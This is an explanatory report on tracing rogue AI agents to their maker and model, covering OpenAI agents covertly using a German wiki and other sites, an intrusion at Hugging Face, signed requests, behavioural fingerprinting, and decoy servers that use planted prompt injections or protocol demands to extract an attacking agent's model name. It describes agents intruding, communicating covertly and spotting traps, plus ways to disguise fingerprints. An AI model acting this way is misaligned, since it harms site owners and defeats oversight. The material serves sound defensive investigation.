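Tests run in batches, so the days were not independent and the true figure is less extreme, but something still changed around 22 June. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI intervened, because the silence began a day after the first visit from its addresses. That is plausible, but the calculation would give the same result if a test had ended as planned. Most of the visits also came later. The researchers date 30 percent of all the activity by individuals at OpenAI to 26 June, four days after the agents had stopped.

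Together, this evidence made OpenAI the likely source before the company had confirmed anything. A hoaxer would have had to write some 17,000 posts full of test answers, under thousands of names, on a wiki that hardly anybody read. Another company's agents might have called themselves OpenAI's by mistake, and the names might even have drawn OpenAI's staff to the wiki. But those staff would also have had to notice a nearly abandoned German wiki within a week of the surge, which is much easier to explain if the agents were their own.

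The visits are weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses them, among other evidence, to argue that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The visits do show that someone using OpenAI's network had seen the wiki by then, but an address can't show whether that person was an engineer following a link or an executive with the power to stop the agents. Reuters' unnamed sources, whom Willison quotes, said only that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago".

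### Later finds and fake posts

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing more sites.

By 9 September, six investigators or groups had reported such finds. Those who spoke to Satter and Seetharaman for *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* agreed that there were more than ten further sites, but their counts differed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had 18, and Von Arx's group had 23. Many of the investigators looked for identical strings of text that appeared on the German wiki and elsewhere at about the same time. They also compared usernames and looked for the same obscure questions, such as how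 common cancer is in Iowa. In some cases they traced the activity to Azure addresses.

Matching text in this way connects two sites with each other but not with a company, so a link to OpenAI found only through such a match depends on the wiki agents having been identified correctly. A long random code that appears on two sites in the same hour is very hard to explain by coincidence, but two agents from different companies could easily ask the same question about Iowa. Axios reported that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company, and that nobody had independently confirmed many of the finds.

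Fake posts began to appear after the report was published. Anyone who read it could learn the agents' names, topics and style, and many of the affected sites let visitors edit pages freely. A resemblance to the published messages was therefore much weaker evidence after 4 September than before. Investigators can rely instead on posts that a server recorded, or an archive copied, before that date. They can't rely on the date typed inside a post, because a hoaxer can choose it. This is another reason to preserve the original records before publishing, and to keep a few distinctive details private so that investigators can check later finds for details an imitator could not have read.

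### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI's first reported response, on 4 September, only denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day the company acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. That settled the main question of whose agents they were. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not say what it had known or when it had learned of the episode. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not give the date.

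Confirmation of the other sites came more slowly. When Reuters asked how many sites its agents had used, OpenAI did not answer directly. It said it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else that matched the severity or scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. Later that month, Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The research group Transluce had also examined this kind of activity. The acknowledgement of the German wiki does not by itself confirm every site on the volunteers' lists.

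### A company but not a version

None of this showed outsiders which model version had written the posts, because Azure addresses, fetch-tool requests and visits by staff would look the same for any OpenAI model. The agents' names did not identify it either. "OAIResearchMar26" may contain a date, but it is not the name of a known model. OpenAI said which models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but when it acknowledged the wiki incident, it did not say which model was involved.

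The answer from the Hugging Face case also may not apply to the wiki posts. Von Arx and colleagues believe that a different group of agents was responsible for them, and two groups at one company may run on different models.

The agents may not all have run on the same version of the model. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were in testing or in training. Weights normally stay fixed during a test, but training changes them repeatedly. If the agents were in training, those that posted on 24 May and those that posted on 20 June could have run on different saved states of the same model. OpenAI could find out by comparing the post times with its records of which weights were running.

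## Checking the names, labels and signatures an agent presents

The agents on the German wiki picked their own usernames, which anyone could have typed. An agent's software also attaches more formal labels to its requests and its work, some of which contain a model's name. Before relying on a label, an investigator should find out who wrote it and who could have changed it.

| Label | Who writes it | Who could change it | What it usually names |
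|---|---|---|---|
| Model field in an API response | The host's software | A reseller or any other service that passes the response on | A model ID |
| User-agent string in a web request | The browser or harness | The operator, often with one setting | A browser or fetch tool |
| Author line on a code commit (a saved change to a program) | The version-control program Git, from settings on the machine | Whoever makes the commit or later rewrites the history | A person or a coding agent |
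| Client name in a tool protocol | The maker of the harness | Anyone who can edit the harness | The harness and its release |

The model field is the most useful of these when it comes straight from the developer's servers. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model can still return the name of the model its customer paid for.

User-agent strings are much easier to find, because most web servers log them, but they seldom help identify an agent. In August 2025 Willison looked at the headers sent by ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web for its users, and found that its user-agent string named the Chrome browser. The reason for this can be innocent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent that uses a browser may present itself as that browser so that pages display properly.

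Git does not check the author name on a commit. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message crediting themselves, occasionally with the model's name, but a person can type the same line or delete it. The account that uploaded the commit to a site such as GitHub is better evidence of who was responsible, though not of which model was used. In the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, the harness sends its own name and release number when it connects. The tool's owner may therefore learn which harness was used but not which model.

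None of these labels comes with proof that it is accurate. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that an attacker can copy any system name that appears in a request.

### The identifier that exposed Composer 2

A label is most convincing when its author had no reason to write it falsely and didn't expect outsiders to read it. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from another company's model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer using the name Fynn found out within hours. Fynn sent the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes requests on and lets its owner read them. One request asked for this model:

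`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company that makes Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. "0317" is probably a date.

Cursor staff were unlikely to have written "kimi" if it were untrue, because the company had commercial reasons not to mention Kimi. VentureBeat points to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion as an AI research company and to the political sensitivity of Chinese models. The name could in principle have been left over from an abandoned experiment, but Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Moonshot also confirmed it, and said that Cursor used the model through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

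The identifier named the base model but did not show how much Cursor had changed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's estimate that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on the company's own coding benchmark, compared with 36 percent for Kimi K2.5. Someone investigating a harmful Composer 2 agent would therefore need the names of both models.

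Fynn could read the request because the tool was running on Fynn's own computer. The owner of a website that a Composer 2 agent visited would not have received the request. Cursor quickly blocked this kind of interception, so an investigator who has access to a harness should record its traffic before the next update.

### How a signed web request works

A website can get stronger evidence than a typed name if the agent signs its requests. HTTP Message Signatures is a web standard for signing requests, and Web Bot Auth, a draft scheme, applies it to bots and agents. ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

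1. **The key directory.** OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on chatgpt.com. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

2. **The signature.** For each request, OpenAI's software chooses which parts to sign and computes a signature over them with the private key. It then adds three headers. Signature-Agent gives the site that publishes the keys, Signature-Input lists the signed parts, the key and the expiry time, and Signature holds the signature itself.

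3. **The check.** The website, or a security company that filters its traffic, gets the public key from the directory and tests the signature against the request it received. The test fails if somebody has altered a signed part or used a different private key. Fetching the directory is essential, because anyone can type "https://chatgpt.com" into a header.

The signature on the request that Willison captured was valid for exactly one hour. It covered the website's name, the page's path, the method (such as fetching a page or submitting something) and the Signature-Agent header, but not the body, which would contain any submitted text. If an agent posted a threat on a forum with a signature like this one, the signature would show that OpenAI's service signed a request to post on that page, but someone who intercepted the request could have resent it within the hour with different words. Agents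 can guard against this by also signing a digest of the body, which the draft by Meunier and Major allows but does not require. Willison's request also contained a one-time number that helps a website spot repeated requests.

Checking a signature months later requires the three headers, the signed parts of the request and the public key. Many servers don't log the headers, and keys expire. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes a copy of OpenAI's directory that lists the key from Willison's request with an expiry date of 8 August 2025, four days after the request. An investigator should therefore save a copy of the directory with the logs.

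### A signature identifies a service

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. For ChatGPT agent, this is very good evidence that the request came from OpenAI's service, but it does not identify the model. The directory that Castle reproduces contains a key, its dates, the service's address and a stated purpose, "ai". OpenAI could change the model behind the service and keep signing with the same key.

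The signature also doesn't identify the person who gave the agent its task. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the "operator", meaning the company that runs the service. It classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it.

The same service can also appear under different names. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* uses a new name for the browser, but the security and hosting companies that recognise its traffic still use older ones. Akamai lists it as "ChatGPT Agent", Vercel as "chatgpt-operator", and one Cloudflare menu as "dots, OpenAI". Someone comparing logs from three websites could easily count one agent as three.

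The lack of a signature means very little. Most web requests are unsigned, and an operator who wants to hide can simply not sign.

### Why a model may give another model's name

An investigator who can talk to an agent can ask which model it is, but the answer may be wrong. A model can't inspect its own weights or look up the name of the file that holds them. It answers from its training and the text in its context, and either can lead it to give the wrong name.

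Much of the text that developers train models on is about other companies' assistants. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant tended to claim that OpenAI had made it. As more assistants appeared in the training text, the answer came to depend on context, and "DeepSeek" was more likely in Chinese. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, the model hy3-preview named itself correctly 98.2 percent of the time when asked in simplified Chinese and 0.9 percent of the time in French.

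Distillation can also pass on a name, because a model trained to imitate another's answers may learn how that model introduces itself. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has introduced itself as Claude, and that Anthropic reports Moonshot distilled millions of exchanges with Claude. When testers supplied the start of its answer, K3 even produced dated model IDs such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", so a precise answer can still be wrong.

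The system prompt can also supply a name, true or false. In *The Aria Test*, a small experiment, most models given the prompt "You are Aria, who are you?" answered that they were Aria, though some still named their real developer. The operator may not have written the prompt, since some hosts add hidden ones. This makes it hard to interpret a mismatch between the model a user selects and the name it gives. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported selecting Claude Opus and getting the answer "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". The tool could have been running the wrong model or giving the right model a prompt with the wrong name.

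How often models give a false name depends on the questions they are asked. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a March 2026 test in which 38 of 102 models gave a false identity when asked plain questions such as "What is your name?" with no system prompt. The test left out another 25 models because every available host added a hidden prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models, or 27 percent, claimed a developer other than their own.

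*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used trickier questions, hidden in stories, puzzles and pictures. It measured the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity, which ranged from 0 to 82 percent across 16 models. These figures are rough because another model judged the answers, and a manual check found that it sometimes confused direct claims with hedged ones. But the differences between versions are too large for those errors to explain. The rate fell from 61 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent for K2.6, and from 74 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

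OpenAI was the most common false answer in *Just Ask*, so an agent's claim that OpenAI made it is weak evidence. Unless it appears in the system prompt, an obscure name is stronger evidence, because few other models would have learned it. A false answer can also be a clue to a model's lineage. In the same study, ByteDance's UI-TARS named Alibaba Cloud, and the version described earlier does derive from an Alibaba model. But Krishna and Jain treat their results as only suggestive of distillation, since ordinary training text can produce the same mistake. The same caution applies when an intruding agent names its model to a decoy service.

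### IDs that would name the model

Neither today's signatures nor a model's own answers reliably identify the model's version. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching that information to the agent in an "agent card" that describes its underlying system, including whether it is a fine-tuned variant of another model.

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes a two-part identifier. One part is the same for every copy of a system, and the other is unique to an *instance*, roughly one user's session. An agent running on the invented model Heron 3.2 might have the ID "heron-3.2:88417". The first part would change whenever the underlying model changed, and a fine-tuned system would get a new first part linked to the original. If agents deleted backups at three companies, the shared "heron-3.2" would connect the cases, and the second part would help the host find the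 session involved in each.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a more exact model field, a hash of the model's weights. The hash would distinguish even two saved states from the same training run, which outsiders could not do for the wiki agents. It may be too exact for some purposes, because quantising a model changes the hash, so an investigator would still need something linking the quantised model to the original.

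The most serious objection is that an ID can be false. An attacker could forge one or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures make forgery harder, but they can't show that the company filled in the model field correctly. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the published document describing the system. They warn that relying too heavily on IDs could lead to innocent users being accused, and they say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive. The proposal also works best when a host runs the agent and can issue the ID. People who run open-weight models on their own machines would have to request one, which a criminal has no reason to do.

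Companies may also object that a model field would expose trade secrets. Cursor's silence about Kimi shows that the name of a base model can be commercially sensitive. A public model field could also help attackers find agents that run on a model with a known weakness. One answer is to show most parties only a meaningless code and let authorities look up the model behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities of the people behind agents in this way. The intermediary could hold model names too. A victim would then need the intermediary's cooperation, or a legal order, to learn which model was involved.

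## Inferring the model from actions observed passively

An agent's actions may help to identify its model even if the agent gives no label, or only one that anybody could have typed. For example, the wholesaler whose catalogue an agent copied knows which pages the agent opened, in what order and how quickly. Researchers call a pattern of behaviour that they can match to a known model a *fingerprint*, and they have trained classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) to find these matches. The classifiers work well when their training examples come from the same task and harness as the session under investigation, and much less well otherwise.

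### Why models act differently on the same task

An agent usually has several reasonable next actions at each step of a task. An agent fixing a bug, for example, can read another file, run the tests or start editing. The model's training determines how likely it is to choose each one, and small differences in preference between models add up over dozens of steps.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the logs of ten coding agents working on SWE-bench, a standard set of software bugs. In the same harness, Claude 3 Opus took an average of 17 steps per task and Claude 4 took 65. Sixty percent of Claude 4's transitions between actions were from one file read to another, while GPT-4o tended to edit right after running a test. A classifier that used such patterns matched 85.7 percent of unseen logs to the right agent, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. These are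 older models, though, and the logs came from the agents' side, so they included steps that a target might never record.

One of the ten agents ran on a model trained on the recorded work of Claude 3.7. By Oderinwale's measure, the distance between its mix of actions and Claude 3.7's was about half the distance between other pairs of models. A classifier could therefore misidentify such a model as the one whose work it was trained on.

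Models also differ in speed. A model that reasons at length before each action leaves longer pauses, but a slow server does too, so the length of a pause reflects the hardware as well as the model.

### How a classifier works

Suppose the wholesaler wants to know which of 14 models copied the catalogue. An investigator first runs each model on similar tasks and records the sessions, so the model behind each one is known. The investigator then turns each session into a row of numbers, called *features*, such as the number of clicks and the average pause between them. A training program looks for combinations of features that separate the models. One popular program, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each made of questions like "was the average pause longer than four seconds?". Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors, and together the trees give every candidate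 model a score.

The investigator then tests the classifier on sessions that played no part in training. A common measure of the result is the F1 score, which combines two others. Say that the test includes 75 sessions by model A, and that the classifier answers "A" 80 times and is right in 60 of them. Its *precision* is 60/80 = 0.75, the share of its "A" answers that are right. Its *recall* is 60/75 = 0.80, the share of A's sessions that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

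F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by answering "A" every time. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the models. *Weighted F1* weights each model's score by its number of examples, so good results for a common model can hide bad results for a rare one.

So far the classifier always picks one of the 14 models. To let it answer "none of these", the investigator needs a measure of how unfamiliar a session is and a cut-off. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a study of coding agents, describes one way to do this. Training maps each example to a point in a space where examples from the same agent lie close together. The program then compares a new example with the centre of each cluster and reports an unknown agent if even the nearest centre is not similar enough. A stricter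 cut-off catches more unknown agents but also rejects more genuine matches. To test the rule, the investigator can leave one known model out of training and count how many of its sessions the rule rejects.

### Fourteen models on Wikipedia and Amazon

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on web-browsing agents. They gave 14 models 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. The Wikipedia tasks were questions from 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES that require facts from several pages. The Amazon tasks were to find products matching descriptions from WebShop and DeepShop. The researchers used half of the tasks to train the classifier, a quarter to choose its settings and a quarter to test it. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, and worked from screenshots alone.

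A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, keypresses and page changes to the nearest millisecond. The researchers computed 41 features from each session, including the time before the first action, the spread of click positions, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and how often it pressed keys like Enter rather than letters. An ordinary server log contains few of these details. The wholesaler could use this method only if its pages already had such a script when the agent arrived.

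XGBoost was the best of the five types of classifier tested. The paper's summary reports up to 96 percent F1, which is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on 2WikiMultiHop. Macro F1 across all 14 models was between 73 and 79 percent, depending on the collection of tasks, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. The lowest score for a single model was 45 percent, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop.

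The classifier did more than separate good models from bad ones. UI-TARS answered only 3 percent of the FRAMES questions correctly but was among the easiest models to identify, with an F1 of 90 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88 percent correctly and had an F1 of 69 percent.

Macro F1 improved greatly with longer sessions, from 27 percent after ten recorded events to 56 percent after 50 and 72 percent after 100, close to the 75 percent for complete sessions. An agent that copies a whole catalogue generates far more than 100 events, but one that only opens a page and fills in a form may not generate enough to identify its model. Macro F1 was also higher with fewer candidates. On 2WikiMultiHop, it was 97 percent with two candidates and 78 percent with all 14, so ruling models out first with network traces or other evidence is worthwhile.

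Timing was the most useful information, especially how much the pauses varied, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. An operator could add random delays to disguise these patterns. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added such delays, a classifier trained on ordinary sessions became much less accurate as the delays grew. After they retrained it on delayed sessions, the classifier recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agent clicked, which keys it pressed and how often it followed links.

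Changing the instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers told four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure, macro F1 fell from 92 to 44 percent, and retraining on sessions with the new instructions raised it to 96 percent. Neither disguise removes the fingerprint, but retraining helps only if an investigator notices the disguise and imitates it. The investigator may be able to see random delays in a log, but not an unknown operator's system prompt.

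### When the right model is missing from the list

All of these scores come from closed-set tests, in which the true model is always one of the candidates. Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran an open-set test. They left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13, and measured how well it separated the left-out model's sessions from theirs.

The measure for this is *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen session from the unknown model gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen session from a known model. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of session without requiring anyone to choose a cut-off.

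Most of the models scored above 0.60, which is better than chance but far from reliable. GPT-5.4 had the best result, 0.84 on 2WikiMultiHop. Seed-2.0-Lite had an F1 of 93 percent on WebShop when it was on the list, but scored 0.38 there when it was left off. The classifier usually rated Seed-2.0-Lite's sessions as more familiar than those of models it had trained on.

A closed-set classifier learns where to draw the line between the models it knows, but not how far each one's normal behaviour extends. Suppose model A usually pauses for two seconds and model B for six, and the classifier draws the line at about four. A new model that pauses for 15 seconds is far over on B's side, so the classifier labels it B with high confidence. If the new model had been in the training data, its long pauses would have made it the easiest of the three to identify. Something like this probably happened with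 Seed-2.0-Lite.

High confidence is therefore no evidence that the true model was on the list. *AgenTag*'s rule, which measures similarity directly, did better, averaging an AUROC of 0.84 across five coding agents. Ghaleb still considers that good enough only for choosing which cases a person should review.

### Shell commands on a decoy server

Intruders often type commands on a server rather than click on web pages. Trace, a method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), identifies a model's family from the commands an attacking agent runs on a decoy server. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right family in 98 percent of sessions.

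They also point out that the test was narrow. It used seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario resembling a capture-the-flag exercise (a practice hacking puzzle). The task never varied, and the test sessions were of the same kind as the training sessions. With only one model per family, it is impossible to tell whether Trace recognised the family or only that model, so it might not place a newer version of a model in the same family. The 98 percent result shows that seven known models solve one known puzzle in recognisably different ways. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that Trace could identify an unknown agent intruding on a company's network.

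Pasquini and colleagues give a more realistic idea of how accurate identification is when conditions change, although they analysed not commands but short texts that their decoy services induce intruders to write. Their classifier had to choose among 15 candidate models using these texts alone. It identified the right model in 36 to 54 percent of sessions when either the task or the harness was new to it.

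### Writing style and code contributions

Researchers have been identifying models from their text for longer than from their actions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five companies' chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of 97.1 percent of new responses. Shuffling the words in each response hardly reduced the accuracy, so most of the information was in the choice of words. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model reworded or translated the text. Sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is, made very little detectable difference to the text.

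Versions were much harder to tell apart than companies. Accuracy among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 80.4 percent accuracy for the family and 49.6 percent for the individual model. The browsing study found almost no such gap, as grouping its 14 models into families raised average F1 on 2WikiMultiHop only from 79 to 81 percent. This may be because models of different sizes work at different speeds even when they write alike.

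The agents on the German wiki left plenty of text for this kind of analysis. It is still unknown which model version wrote it, though, and the version is the hardest thing to identify from text.

Coding agents also leave public text on GitHub, where they write commit messages and descriptions of the changes they propose. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 proposed changes from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its classifier identified the agent with a weighted F1 of 97.2 percent. However, Codex had written 65 percent of the proposals and was very easy to recognise. The classifier missed 43 percent of the proposals from Claude Code, which made up 1.4 percent of the total.

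In *AgenTag*, a follow-up on the same data, Ghaleb removed the agents' names, links and credit lines before training. Weighted F1 was still 96 percent, while macro F1 was 84 percent. The agents differed mainly in how they described their changes. In a more balanced sample, the descriptions and commit messages gave an F1 of 89 percent, compared with only 59 percent for the code. Copilot opened 97 percent of its proposals with a commit called "Initial plan". Codex's typical commit message was 35 characters long, and Claude Code's was 231.

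Removing the credit lines thoroughly mattered because a one-line message with a credit line underneath looks like a longer message. Before Ghaleb removed them, 84 percent of Devin's commit messages seemed to have several lines, and afterwards 28 percent did. A classifier that relies on such lines fails when an operator switches them off. A classifier using text alone had an F1 of 72 percent for Claude Code with all the identifying marks in place and 45 percent without them.

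These classifiers identify a product, which combines a harness with whatever model it uses at the time. The proposals date from December 2024 to July 2025, before Cursor's Composer 2. If Cursor's way of describing changes stayed the same, the classifier would output "Cursor" for both the old and new models. A product's name can still identify the provider if the product runs only on its maker's models. Kang and colleagues treat ChatGPT agent as a single bundle of harness and model for this reason.

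### When the task, harness and version are all unknown

In a real investigation, the available training examples rarely match the case. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the effects of several kinds of mismatch by changing one condition at a time between training and testing.

| What changed between training and testing | Number of candidates | Macro F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 73–79% | 7% |
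| The collection of tasks, on the same website | 14 | 41–56% | 7% |
| The website | 14 | 26–30% | 7% |
| The harness | 6 | 10–21% | 17% |
| The wording of the instructions | 4 | 44% | 25% |
| The software that runs the model | 3 | 83–84% | 33% |

A new harness was the worst of these, reducing the classifier to guessing. The classifier also failed completely in some cases, which can't be seen in the averages. It identified Qwen3.5-27B on FRAMES with an F1 of 97 percent when trained on FRAMES, but below 2 percent when trained on 2WikiMultiHop, another set of questions for the same website. The classifier may have learned about the conditions in which the training sessions ran, such as the speed of the server, as well as about the model.

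The study did not test changing the task, website and harness all at once, but the results are unlikely to be better than when only the harness changes. An investigator should not simply run a classifier trained elsewhere on the logs of an unknown intrusion and report its prediction.

Version changes are less well studied. Ghaleb trained a classifier on the earliest 70 percent of the coding proposals and tested it on the rest. Macro F1 fell from 81 to 75 percent, a modest loss, but the dataset covers only about seven months. A company can replace a model suddenly, and the new one may behave quite differently.

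A better approach is to recreate the case. The investigator can often tell from the logs roughly what the agent was trying to do, and the owner of the target can provide a copy of the site or server. The investigator can then run the candidate models on that copy, using several likely tasks and the most common harnesses, and train a classifier on the combined data. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy. Training on both collections of tasks for a website gave a macro F1 of 71 to 81 percent, and training on both harnesses gave 74 to 81 percent with six candidates. This need not be expensive, since collecting their main data took about three days and $2,890 in API fees.

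The investigator should then repeat the training with one harness and one task left out, and test the classifier on them. If the intruder's harness is unknown, the investigator should report the accuracy from this test. If that accuracy is close to chance, the classifier's answer is of very little use. If it is around 50 percent with 15 candidates, the answer can help decide which provider to contact first, but it can't support an accusation. Even if the accuracy is higher, the investigator has to take into account how widely each model is used.

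Recreating the case does not help when investigators can't run the right model. OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face, so nobody outside the company could have collected examples of its behaviour without special access. A closed-set classifier would have named another model, possibly GPT-5.6 Sol. That answer would at least have identified the right company, but none of these tests shows that a classifier usually matches an unfamiliar model to its closest relative.

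## Setting decoy services that draw out an attacker's identity

The owner of a server can't question an agent that is breaking into it, because the text that the model writes to its harness never reaches the server. Methods such as LLMmap, which study a model's replies to chosen questions, therefore don't work here. But the owner does control which services answer the agent, what they require before they release anything, and how long they take to reply. A decoy service has no real users, so the owner can design every step of it to bring out differences between models.

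A decoy has to be in place before the agent arrives, so it can't identify the agent behind an earlier intrusion unless that agent comes back.

### The planted instructions of 2024

The first decoys for AI agents used *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that it obeys them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) hid such instructions in the welcome message, command output and files of fake servers. One instruction was to run a made-up command, "cat8193". An ordinary attack program would ignore this. A person might comply, but would need several seconds to read and type, while the agents they tested usually replied within 1.7 seconds. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, eight of them possibly by AI agents. The method could show that an attacker was probably an agent, but not which model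 it ran on.

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used planted instructions more aggressively, to trap attacking agents in pointless work or make them give the defender access to the attacker's machine. This was over 95 percent effective against agents running on models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Planted instructions work less well now because developers train their models to resist them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 tries succeeded in 5.5 percent of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5.

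A failed attempt to draw out the model's name also warns the agent. For their 2026 study of intrusions by AI agents, Pasquini and colleagues built versions of one decoy that differed only in how they tried to obtain the name. One version required it before an agent could connect, and others planted a request for it. Agents running on five models gave their own model's name in 14 of 15 runs with the requirement and in none of 30 runs with the planted request. Every agent that met the planted text called it a prompt injection while still attacking, and one ended its report to its operator by warning that the server was a trap for AI agents. The researchers had copied a well-known text word for word, changing only its goal, so a text written for this purpose might do somewhat better.

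### A name in exchange for keys

The system that won this comparison is Shibboleth, which takes its name from the Bible story in which people's pronunciation of that word gave away where they came from. One of its decoys appears to hold the access keys for a group of electrical substations. An attacking agent has to get through these steps:

1. **Connecting.** The decoy uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and rejects any connection that doesn't state which model the visitor uses for "sampling". Sampling is a real, optional feature of the protocol that lets a server ask the visitor's model to write something, so the requirement looks like a technical detail.

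2. **Giving a usable name.** The decoy accepts only names in a form like "vendor/model". It rejects placeholders such as "test-model" and a list of names that agents often borrow. The error message describes the format but never includes a valid example, because agents would copy it.

3. **Writing.** Before it releases a site's keys, the decoy requires an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note. It rejects very short texts and exact repeats. Real companies often demand this kind of paperwork before a change.

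4. **Collecting the prize.** After the last text, the decoy releases the fake keys, and the agent can ask for another site's.

Pasquini and colleagues measure how useful such a step is by its *discriminative power*, δ. This is the average, over all pairs of different model-and-harness combinations, of the total variation distance between what the two enter at that step. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability. Suppose that a menu offers two reasons for access. Model A picks "maintenance" 70 percent of the time and "audit" 30 percent, while model B picks them 20 and 80 percent of the time. The distance is

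½ × (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8|) = 0.5

If both models always picked "maintenance", the distance would be 0 and the step would not help tell them apart. If they never picked the same reason, the distance would be 1 and a single visit would be enough.

Nobody can calculate δ exactly for free text, so the researchers estimated it with simulated attacks. Claude Opus 5 designed each decoy, agents attacked it, and another agent tried to sort the recordings by attacker. The attacking agents then answered questions about whether they had suspected a trap, and Claude used their answers to improve the design. The simulated attacks used the five models that had proved hardest to identify among the 15 in the final test, so the final results may be somewhat better than the decoys would achieve on models not used to design them.

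### Choosing among several names

Agents often give more than one name. Across three decoys, they declared their true model in 89 percent of runs, a false one in 32 percent, and both in 25 percent. One Grok 4.6 agent tried 69 different strings in 123 connection attempts. The false names were mostly placeholders or names of retired models, and hardly any belonged to another of the 15 models. Thirteen of the 15 wrongly called themselves "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022" at some point.

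The researchers therefore take the first *valid* name, meaning the first one that has the right format, refers to a language model and is not on the list of commonly borrowed names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 first declared six retired models, and the decoy rejected them all. Its seventh try, "claude-sonnet-5-20250929", was valid, and the rule correctly picked it over the older Claude model that the agent named next. Taking the first name, valid or not, would have been right in 76 percent of runs. The rule was right in 89 percent, and failed in only one of the runs where the agent gave its true name.

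Even a correct name can contain a wrong detail. The date in "claude-sonnet-5-20250929" comes from the official ID of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an investigator can't rely on it to identify the release. The rule would also fail if an attacker were using a model on the list of borrowed names.

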